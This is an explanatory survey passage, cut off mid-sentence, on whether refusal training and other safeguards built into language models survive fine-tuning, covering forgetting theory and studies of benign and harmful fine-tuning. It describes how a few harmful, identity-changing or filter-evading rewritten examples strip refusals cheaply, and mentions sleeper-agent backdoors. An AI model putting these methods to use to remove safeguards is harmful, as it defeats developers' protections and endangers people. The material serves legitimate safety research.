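# Do Safety Mechanisms Built into a Neural Network Survive Further Training?

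## What is a built-in safety mechanism, and what would its survival mean?

A built-in safety mechanism is a behavior, or a deliberate gap in knowledge, that the developer of a neural network puts into the network itself to prevent harm. The most familiar example is refusal. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, answers "I can't fulfill that request." In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) briefly trained that model on a collection of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. When they repeated the request, the model began writing a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on school math problems instead, it still refused.

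Developers also put protections around a model, such as filters on what users type and what the model returns. These protections are separate programs, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model on their own machine. Removing a mechanism that training built into the network is harder, but that person can train the model further. The developer can too, as can a business that wants the model to answer insurance questions. Whether a built-in mechanism survives depends on the kind of mechanism, on who does the later training, and largely on what counts as survival.

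### How a model gets its behavior

A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A long list of numbers, called *weights*, determines how it does this calculation. To train the model, a developer chooses a *loss*, a number that increases as the model's outputs get further from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* then calculates small changes to all the weights at once that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process on the next batch of examples. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is a small step size. The procedure doesn't distinguish the weights that produce refusals from the rest.

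Training has two phases, the first much larger than the second. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and in *post-training*, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for one family of models: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days. Refusal training is part of post-training, so it begins after the model has already learned about subjects such as robbery. Some refusal behavior is also present by then, since *SafeEvo* (2026) measured refusal rates of 15 to 48% in models that had only been pretrained.

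*Fine-tuning* means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, express this as finding the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimizes Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), where u is a user's request, s the standing instructions before it, and a the answer to imitate. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training shifts it towards those that earn more reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents alongside SFT. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is right, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human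 Feedback* (2025) describes as the newest type of post-training.

Most people who fine-tune a large model use LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small trained correction, W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B and an A of rank 8 hold about 65,500 between them. *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters on GPT-3 than with full fine-tuning. In experiments from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1.

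### What a developer can install

Refusal is a trained behavior. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, and gradient descent finds weights that produce refusals. Because no one writes an explicit rule, researchers have had to look for the mechanism in the trained model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced it to one direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer. Removing that direction made chat models mostly stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. This account was probably too simple, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found distinct directions for them. The mechanism still looks small, though. *SafeEvo* isolated refusal circuits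 containing under 1% of a model's parameters, and disabling them brought refusal close to zero.

The safety mechanism also seems to work in two steps, first recognizing that a request is harmful and then producing a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that post-training mainly strengthens the second step and adds little to the first. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction.

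A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is usually an attack, and Casper and colleagues worry that as an open model passes from one person to another, each has a chance to plant one. But some watermarks work the same way, using an implanted quirk that lets an owner identify the model later. Researchers also plant backdoors in models called sleeper agents to test whether safety training removes them, and in that case it is bad if the backdoor survives.

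A knowledge edit alters one stored fact. As a safeguard, it is meant to make the model wrong about a hazardous procedure, so that its answer is useless even if it doesn't refuse. Casper and colleagues consider knowledge editing an unsolved problem because edits generalize unreliably, interfere with other interventions and have ripple effects on related stored facts.

Researchers build other components by hand or try to hold them fixed. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used a tool called Tracr that compiles a small program directly into a network's weights. One of their programs counts how often a chosen letter occurs in a string. Because the researchers know exactly what they put in, they can see how fine-tuning changes it more clearly than anyone can with refusal. Holding weights fixed doesn't guarantee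 that a mechanism survives. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but 66 of the 120 LoRA fine-tunes in the study by Cao and colleagues weakened refusal, because the added matrices feed into the same calculation.

Finally, a developer can try to keep a model from knowing something, either by filtering the material out of the training data or by trying to remove the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Evidence reviewed by Casper and colleagues suggests that filtering out a whole scientific domain can give durable protection, while filtering against simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. This kind of safeguard survives if the model still lacks the knowledge after further training. That training can end the safeguard just by teaching the model the missing material, without damaging anything in the model.

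### Five outcomes for one refusal

After somebody fine-tunes the model that declines to help with robberies, its safety mechanism is *intact* if the model still refuses the same requests at about the same rate and through the same internal process. As far as anyone can tell, the mechanism is intact in the version trained on math problems.

Refusal is *weakened* if the model refuses less often. One answer is too little evidence of this, so Cao and colleagues put 288 harmful requests to every model. The original Llama complied with 0.7% of them, while the LoRA versions with weakened refusal complied with 34 to 59%. The researchers count refusal as weakened when compliance rises by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of their 138 fine-tunes, spread over eight chat models, met that threshold. The threshold is a convention, and, more importantly, a compliance rate of any size doesn't show what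 happened inside the network.

The refusal may only be *masked*, meaning that it no longer shows but a little further training brings it back. If a handful of examples about other crimes is enough to make the model refuse to help with robberies again, most of the mechanism must still have been there. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, saw this in models that had stopped refusing after harmless fine-tuning. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a stock refusal phrase could cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without changing the weights.

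The mechanism may instead be *rerouted*, meaning that it still recognizes its input but now leads to a different output. Cao and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations. They fitted it on the original model and applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last token of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the answer begins, the results varied between models. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the bank request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 in the version that wrote the plan, but only to 1.01 in the version trained on math.

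A probe shows what information a network carries, but not whether the network uses it. Guo and colleagues therefore also swapped activations between a safe model and its fine-tuned copy. They found that the final layers control the switch between refusing and complying, which fits the idea of a broken connection better than the idea of lost recognition.

If the mechanism is *erased*, nothing is left to reconnect. The probe could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and teaching the model to refuse again would take about as much training as the first time. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such forgetting might explain why fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety. None of the 138 models showed such forgetting, at least for the recognition of harm.

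These labels overlap. In the same model, the compliance rate can show that a safeguard is weakened, the retraining test that it is masked, and the probe that it is rerouted. Guo and colleagues treat the easy recovery as evidence for the rerouting. The labels also apply to the abilities a safeguard suppresses. Jain and colleagues found in small, controlled models that fine-tuning rarely removed an ability learned in pretraining. It typically added a thin "wrapper" over the ability, and a few steps of the right training brought the ability back. If this carries over to large models, refusal training only masks the knowledge of how to rob a bank, and fine-tuning that weakens refusal uncovers that knowledge.

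### Who is doing the later training?

The original developer trains a model in several stages. In the Olmo sequence, a safeguard installed during SFT goes through two more training stages before release. Those stages may damage it, but the developer knows the safeguard is there, still has the data that produced it, and can repair it before anyone else sees the model.

Qi and colleagues imagine a company with ordinary aims that adapts a model into a tutor for high school students, trusts the model's original safety training, and never checks it again. If the company uses a provider's fine-tuning service, it uploads examples and the provider runs the training, so the provider can still screen the data and test the result. If the company downloaded an open-weight model instead, no one else can do these checks.

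An adversary who has a model's weights can choose the data, the training method and the number of attempts, and the developer cannot recall the model. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) summarizes, profiled 8,608 publicly shared models whose safeguards had already been removed, and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious.

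Whether a safety mechanism survives further training depends on who does the training. Suppose a model's refusal behavior survives nine out of ten ordinary fine-tunes. The developer's own tests would catch the tenth, but a customer would have a one-in-ten risk of shipping an unsafe product without noticing. That survival rate offers almost no protection against an adversary, who needs only one successful run and can keep trying until they find it. Who does the training also determines which defenses are possible. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that any defense that acts during or after the later fine-tuning requires control over that fine-tuning, which nobody has once the weights are public.

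### Measuring survival

The most common measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the unwanted behavior appears. In safety work, that usually means the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. A person or a program has to decide which answers count as unsafe, and how they decide can affect the ASR more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language. The ASR was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for useful content. Many of the answers counted as successes under the first method simply translated the request back into English.

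The number of attempts also matters. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% after 90 attempts. A model that refuses a request once may therefore comply if asked a hundred times, and success rates measured over different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 1:

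score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A grading model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and these ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal or gibberish gets 0. An average of 0.8 over many requests therefore doesn't mean that the model complied with 80% of them. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, the score was too high by 0.012 on average, while scores based on a search for refusal phrases were too high by 0.484.

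When the threat is an adversary, survival is better measured by the effort needed to remove the mechanism, in training steps, examples, hours or money. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A defense looks sturdier when effort is measured in steps rather than money, because, as Casper and colleagues note, thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

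All of these numbers should be read alongside a test of general ability. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to maximize its harmfulness score, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to anything and still be of little use to a criminal, so they count an attack only if the exam score drops by no more than a tenth. Defenses need the same check, because a model too incompetent to explain how to commit a robbery scores close to 0 on StrongREJECT, just like a model that refuses.

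## Why does further training disturb behavior it was not aimed at?

If a business fine-tunes a chat model on insurance questions, gradient descent lowers the loss on those questions alone, and any change in how the model answers a request about robbing a bank is a side effect. Researchers call severe side effects of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*, and they knew of the problem in small networks decades before chat models existed.

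### From addition tables to language models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989, as *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the sums that involve a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually.

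According to French, this happens because such a network keeps everything it has learned in a single set of weights. Sharing weights lets the network apply what it learned from one sum to another, but it also means that practice on new sums can disrupt its answers to old ones. The damage grows with the overlap between the internal patterns that old and new inputs produce. The order of training also matters. In a companion experiment with two word lists, the network learned both easily when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together. Mixing old examples into new training, called replay, is still a common remedy.

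Modern language models have far more weights, but they forget too. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered models' scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. The models got better at the task in the training data but worse at skills such as following instructions and understanding several languages.

### What one training step does to an old behavior

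Let L_old be the loss on an old behavior, for example on harmful requests paired with refusals, and let L_new be the loss on the new data. One training step changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the step size. For a small step, the resulting change in the old loss is approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new) + ½ η² (∇L_newᵀ H ∇L_new)

Here H is the curvature of L_old, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. The first term depends on the inner product of the two gradients. The step improves the old behavior along with the new one if the inner product is positive, and damages the old behavior if it is negative.

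Suppose, though, that earlier training brought the old behavior to a minimum of its loss. The gradient there is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes whatever the new data contain, and the change in the old loss depends mainly on curvature. Take a network with two weights, a and b, and an old loss of ½(100a² + b²), which has its minimum at a = b = 0. The curvature is 100 along a and 1 along b. Moving a by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while moving b by the same distance raises it by only 0.005. Measuring only how far the weights moved would miss this hundredfold difference in damage.

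Damage also grows faster as the moves continue in the same direction. The first move along a raises the old gradient from zero to 10, and a second move of 0.1 brings the total damage to 2.0. The second move therefore adds 1.5, three times as much as the first, and 1.0 of that comes from the first-order term, which was zero at the start.

Refusal training may well stop short of a minimum, but a version of this analysis still applies. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with an earlier version of itself instead of with correct answers. It uses the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and reaches its minimum, zero, when the two are identical. The first-order term therefore vanishes exactly at the unchanged model, and the curvature, here called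 the Fisher information, determines how much each small change to the weights increases the divergence. Elastic weight consolidation, an older defense, penalizes changes to high-curvature weights for this reason.

The approximation holds only near the starting point, and fine-tuning can move the weights well away from it. French describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change to the weights radically disrupts earlier learning.

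### Which behaviors are exposed

New training can disturb an old behavior only by changing weights that the behavior uses. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in a simple memory network, in which each fact has a key (a vector that represents its subject) and an answer. A training step on a new fact also moves the network's internal state for every old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. If the overlap is 0.3, the old fact's state moves three-tenths as far as the new fact's, and if the overlap is zero, it doesn't move. A behavior that depends on inputs unlike anything in the new data therefore has some protection, which is one reason to expect that a backdoor with a rare trigger could outlast ordinary fine-tuning.

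Refusal has much less of this protection. A harmful request is written in ordinary language, uses the same chat format as a harmless one, and passes through the same layers. The gradients are also likely to conflict. If every new example begins with a helpful answer, the shared part of the updates makes a helpful opening more likely, including after requests the model used to refuse. This may be why training on general instructions undid refusal in the Llama model that Cao and colleagues tested, while training on math problems did not, although the two datasets differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

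### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

The training method also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on math, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies with SFT and others with RL on the same prompts. The RL training rewarded correct answers and did not explicitly penalize drift from the original model. Because training settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of copies with each method and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on six tests of older abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and coding.

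Scores on old tasks stayed nearly flat under RL as accuracy on the new task rose, but they fell under SFT. The drop was sharpest in math, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. A robot-control model showed the same difference between RL and SFT. Increasing model size didn't prevent the losses under SFT, since versions of Qwen with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had the same trade-off on the science questions.

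To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label digits as even or odd and measured how much of its ability to recognize clothes it lost. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network on the *new* task, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%. In the small network, the total change in the weights accounted for only 34%, and a measure that weighted each change by its Fisher information accounted for 58%. Curvature seems to matter, but it is a mediocre predictor of how much a network will forget over a whole training run.

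Their explanation for RL's advantage is that it trains on the model's own outputs, which is called *on-policy* training. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in one wording 60% of the time, a correct answer in a second wording 30% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. RL reinforces both correct wordings in proportion to how often the model already produces them, so it ideally ends up at about 67% and 33%. If the SFT examples all use the second wording, SFT pushes the model towards using it 100% of the time. Both models are now always right, but the SFT model has moved much further from where it started. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) derives a similar result for a simple classifier, in which even correct demonstrations cause forgetting because training also fits their style.

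Two further experiments support this explanation. A form of RL that learned only from correct answers preserved old skills about as well as the full method, so the protection can't come from punishing wrong answers. In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

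Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their work bears more directly on safeguards because two of their tests of existing behavior measured safety. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, since removing RL's usual KL divergence penalty made little difference in most comparisons. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuning moved models further from their starting point in KL divergence, although larger models lost less.

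Several teams challenged this account in 2026. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from the choice of training settings. In one comparison, a lower learning rate (the step size) and smaller batches lowered the score on a tool-use task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on older abilities. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from SFT, and found settings that matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in a version of SFT that used the model's own answers, but the model learned too little. Smaller batches may explain part of the disagreement, since they allow more small steps through the same data.

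*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) isolated the role of on-policy data more cleanly. Small models were trained to match the output probabilities of larger ones, either on text the small model had written or on text from the larger one, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on old tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and which model had written the text made little difference. Such a gap is unsurprising, because moving the weights five times as far in the same direction makes the curvature term 25 times as large.

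RL can also cause substantial forgetting when the new tasks are unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent reasoning tasks in a row. With a standard RL method, accuracy averaged 59.3% when measured on each task right after training on it, but 48.5% across all five at the end. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, so RL lost about half as much. Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when old and new inputs are similar, and that training should control divergence on the old inputs.

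Even that may be an imperfect guide to what happens inside the network. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) one Qwen model used to answer science questions. After SFT, 59.0% of those heads still belonged to the model's circuit for the task, compared with 72.5% after RL. Yet the RL model's outputs on old tasks had diverged further from the original model's. The study tested a single small model, and its RL stage started from the SFT version, so the result is suggestive at best.

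RL's advantage looks real under common settings, but it is probably not inherent to the two methods. *RL's Razor* varied the learning rate and batch size, so its result doesn't depend on one badly chosen SFT run, though gentler settings might have narrowed the gap. The averages in these studies also offer only weak reassurance about safeguards. The main test suite used by Joshi and colleagues includes refusal and resistance to jailbreaks among its nine categories, and if a model stopped refusing entirely, the average of the nine would fall by only about 11 points.

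### Forgetting that leaves the knowledge in place

A network's test scores can fall even when it retains what it learned. French describes early experiments in which networks seemed to have forgotten their first task completely but relearned it very quickly, although later work found that some forgetting is more thorough.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this by training a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, teaching it to answer questions about them, and then training it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the model still had the knowledge, the researchers retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered facts the retraining didn't supply. Accuracy returned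 to almost 100%, and it still recovered to 96% when they retrained the model from the end of the new training.

They call this *spurious forgetting*. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses *task alignment*, its ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The old and new gradients pointed in opposite directions at the start of the new training, and the first 150 steps mostly undid the weight changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions.

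Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted every harmful request in a standard test, but its safety score fell to 0% after they fine-tuned it on ten examples from an attack that Qi and colleagues had devised. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Such a quick recovery suggests that the attack masked refusal rather than removed it, but doesn't prove that the original mechanism came back. The test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have scored just as well.

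Palit and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation of how a model can seem to lose knowledge and then recover it. They trained a model on two groups of invented people whose details came from separate lists, so the two groups shared no hometowns, for instance. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from the second list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and later slowly and permanently declined.

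The collapse happens because all the new facts at first push the model in the same direction, towards the second list. Since the keys of old and new facts are similar, this push shifts the internal states of all the old facts in the same way. The differences between the old facts survive, but the model now favors answers from the wrong list. Once the model begins to learn the individual new facts, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reverses it and the old answers return. Each old fact also drifts separately, and these small changes add up to a lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

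Similar behavior appears in OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model. Fine-tuning it on facts about invented people suppressed facts it already knew. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix largely restored them, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Further training didn't always restore the old facts by itself. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, the old ones never came back during training, but removing the single direction from each update still recovered most of them.

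Refusal could fail in the same way. Harmless fine-tuning would first mask it with a general shift towards compliance, and longer training would then gradually weaken it. This is a conjecture, because Palit and colleagues studied only factual recall, but it would explain why refusal can vanish so quickly and why so few examples can bring it back.

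## Does refusal training survive fine-tuning?

Refusal training rarely survives fine-tuning on answers to harmful requests, even with only ten examples. The effects of fine-tuning on harmless data are much harder to predict. Some models still refuse as reliably as before, while others start complying with a large share of harmful requests. Researchers have only recently begun to work out which harmless examples weaken refusal.

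### The 2023 experiments

Much of this research builds on a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who tested three kinds of training data. The most blatant kind pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. A subtler kind consists of ten conversations in which the model takes on a new, obedient identity but carries out only innocent requests. The third kind is data that a well-meaning customer might use, such as Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

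The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5, the most harmful grade, each time.

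| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples brought GPT-3.5 to 88.8% and Llama to 50.0%, with Llama needing only five gradient steps. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. Screening the data would not have caught everything, because neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the identity-changing examples.

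The increases from ordinary data are smaller, but they matter more to a business that doesn't know it is taking a risk. With every ordinary dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining data may explain the difference.

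Both models are now several generations old, and the result for GPT-3.5 may no longer hold on OpenAI's service. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, and the model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests afterwards. They infer that OpenAI had added safety measures to the service.

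### How much damage does harmless data do?

Published answers to this question differ widely, even for the same model and dataset. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples and found no loss of safety. The model's average harmfulness on the 1-to-5 scale was 1.18 before fine-tuning and 1.13 after. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, also fine-tuned this model on 100 Alpaca examples, but found that it then failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests.

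The two studies used different test requests, training setups and grading methods. Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how harmful each answer was, while Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the grading method alone can change a success rate enormously, so it may account for much of the gap here, though nobody has run the comparison that would settle this.

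How much refusal training survives also depends partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples. Every combination of model and dataset led to more unsafe answers on a test of 440 requests. But in the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied more across repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of the original. A single run on each dataset therefore can't show that one is a few points safer than the other.

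The increases in that study may overstate how much refusal was lost. The paper describes both open-weight models as instruction-tuned, but links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released after pretraining alone. If Fraser and colleagues tested those versions, some of the increase probably comes from the models learning to answer questions at all. The study would then be better evidence that safety tests are unreliable than that fine-tuning removes refusal.

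A more basic reason for the conflicting results is that some harmless examples damage safety much more than others. Guan and colleagues searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, the examples that would change the model most if it trained on them. Fine-tuning on 100 outliers from Alpaca raised average harmfulness to 3.47, and 100 from Dolly raised it to 3.71. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 3.55, while the complete Alpaca and Dolly datasets gave only 1.38 and 1.61.

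Fine-tuning on the outliers, which the researchers had selected using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, also weakened refusal in other models, including the 70-billion-parameter version. Mixing a 1% share of outliers into 2,000 ordinary examples still made the resulting model more harmful. A customer could conceivably create such a mixture by accident, and moderation tools would have little to detect because the examples contain nothing harmful.

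Over 90% of the examples chosen by Guan and colleagues' initial selection method had extremely short answers. Models fine-tuned on them tended to answer harmful requests in a word or two, which limited the harm they could do. After the researchers corrected for length, fine-tuning on the new selection damaged safety even more, and the models gave longer, more detailed answers, so length is only part of what makes an example dangerous.

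### Learning to comply where the model would have refused

Fraser and colleagues also had one of their models write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly. Fine-tuning the model on these answers did far less damage than fine-tuning it on the original ones, although the questions and the training procedure were the same. Much of the harm must therefore come from the difference between the answers in the data and those the model would have given. Shenfeld and colleagues had found the same pattern for forgetting in general.

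In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify a gap between how safety-trained models respond to some harmless requests and the answers in fine-tuning data. The models sometimes refuse these requests because the wording resembles something dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, while a customer's dataset pairs that question with an ordinary, helpful answer. Fine-tuning on that dataset trains the model to comply where it would have refused. Openly harmful examples train the same change on different requests, so what the model learns from the harmless examples may carry over to harmful requests.

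Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens a model's general tendency to refuse only under two conditions. First, the model must start out strongly inclined to refuse the training examples, so that learning to answer them is a large change. Second, there must be no narrow rule that would let the model fit the new answers without weakening that tendency.

To separate the two conditions, one experiment inserted alarming words into harmless instructions, kept the original harmless answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 94% of the instructions when four such words stood together at the end, and 91% when the same words were scattered through the text. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate on a separate set of harmful requests was 5% for the model trained with the words at the end and 69% for the one trained with them scattered.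 A model can learn to ignore words that always appear in the same place, which leaves its refusals of harmful requests largely intact, but it can't learn this rule when the words are scattered.

Removing the shortcut wasn't enough by itself. With a single scattered word, the model initially refused only 33% of the instructions, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 11%. Across all nine combinations of number and position, the initial refusal rate barely predicted the damage from fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.10). Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is probably too large to be due to chance.

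They then rewrote whole instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, again keeping the harmless answers. An automatic safety filter flagged none of the rewritten examples. On the 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, 2.82 after training on the rewritten version, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. Across the three models they tested, the rewritten data raised the harmfulness score above the ordinary-data score by 30% to 48% as much as the openly harmful data did.

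The size of the change also mattered in a more controlled test. Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers but increasingly suspicious instructions. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of them. After fine-tuning on each version, harmfulness was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 for the unaltered examples. They again ran each version only once, but harmfulness rose steadily, as their account predicts.

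The attack success rates in this study probably overstate the danger, because they count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. When the dataset contained only rewritten examples, the rate reached 94%, but average harmfulness was only 2.47, so many of the answers counted as successes would evidently have given a criminal little help.

Wang and colleagues call this effect safety offset learning. It would explain why ordinary data often does little harm, since a chat model already answers almost everything in Alpaca and so has few refusals to unlearn. But it can't be the only way that fine-tuning makes a model less safe. Wang and colleagues also tested 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method from He and colleagues had selected for their potential to damage safety. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 2% of these before training, yet training on them raised its harmfulness on one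 benchmark to 2.24, compared with 1.69 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. Safety offset learning also doesn't easily explain why Cao and colleagues saw the same model lose so much of its refusal after training on general instructions.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Why does so little training undo refusal? One explanation concerns where in an answer refusal training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly changes the first few tokens. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is the product of two factors:

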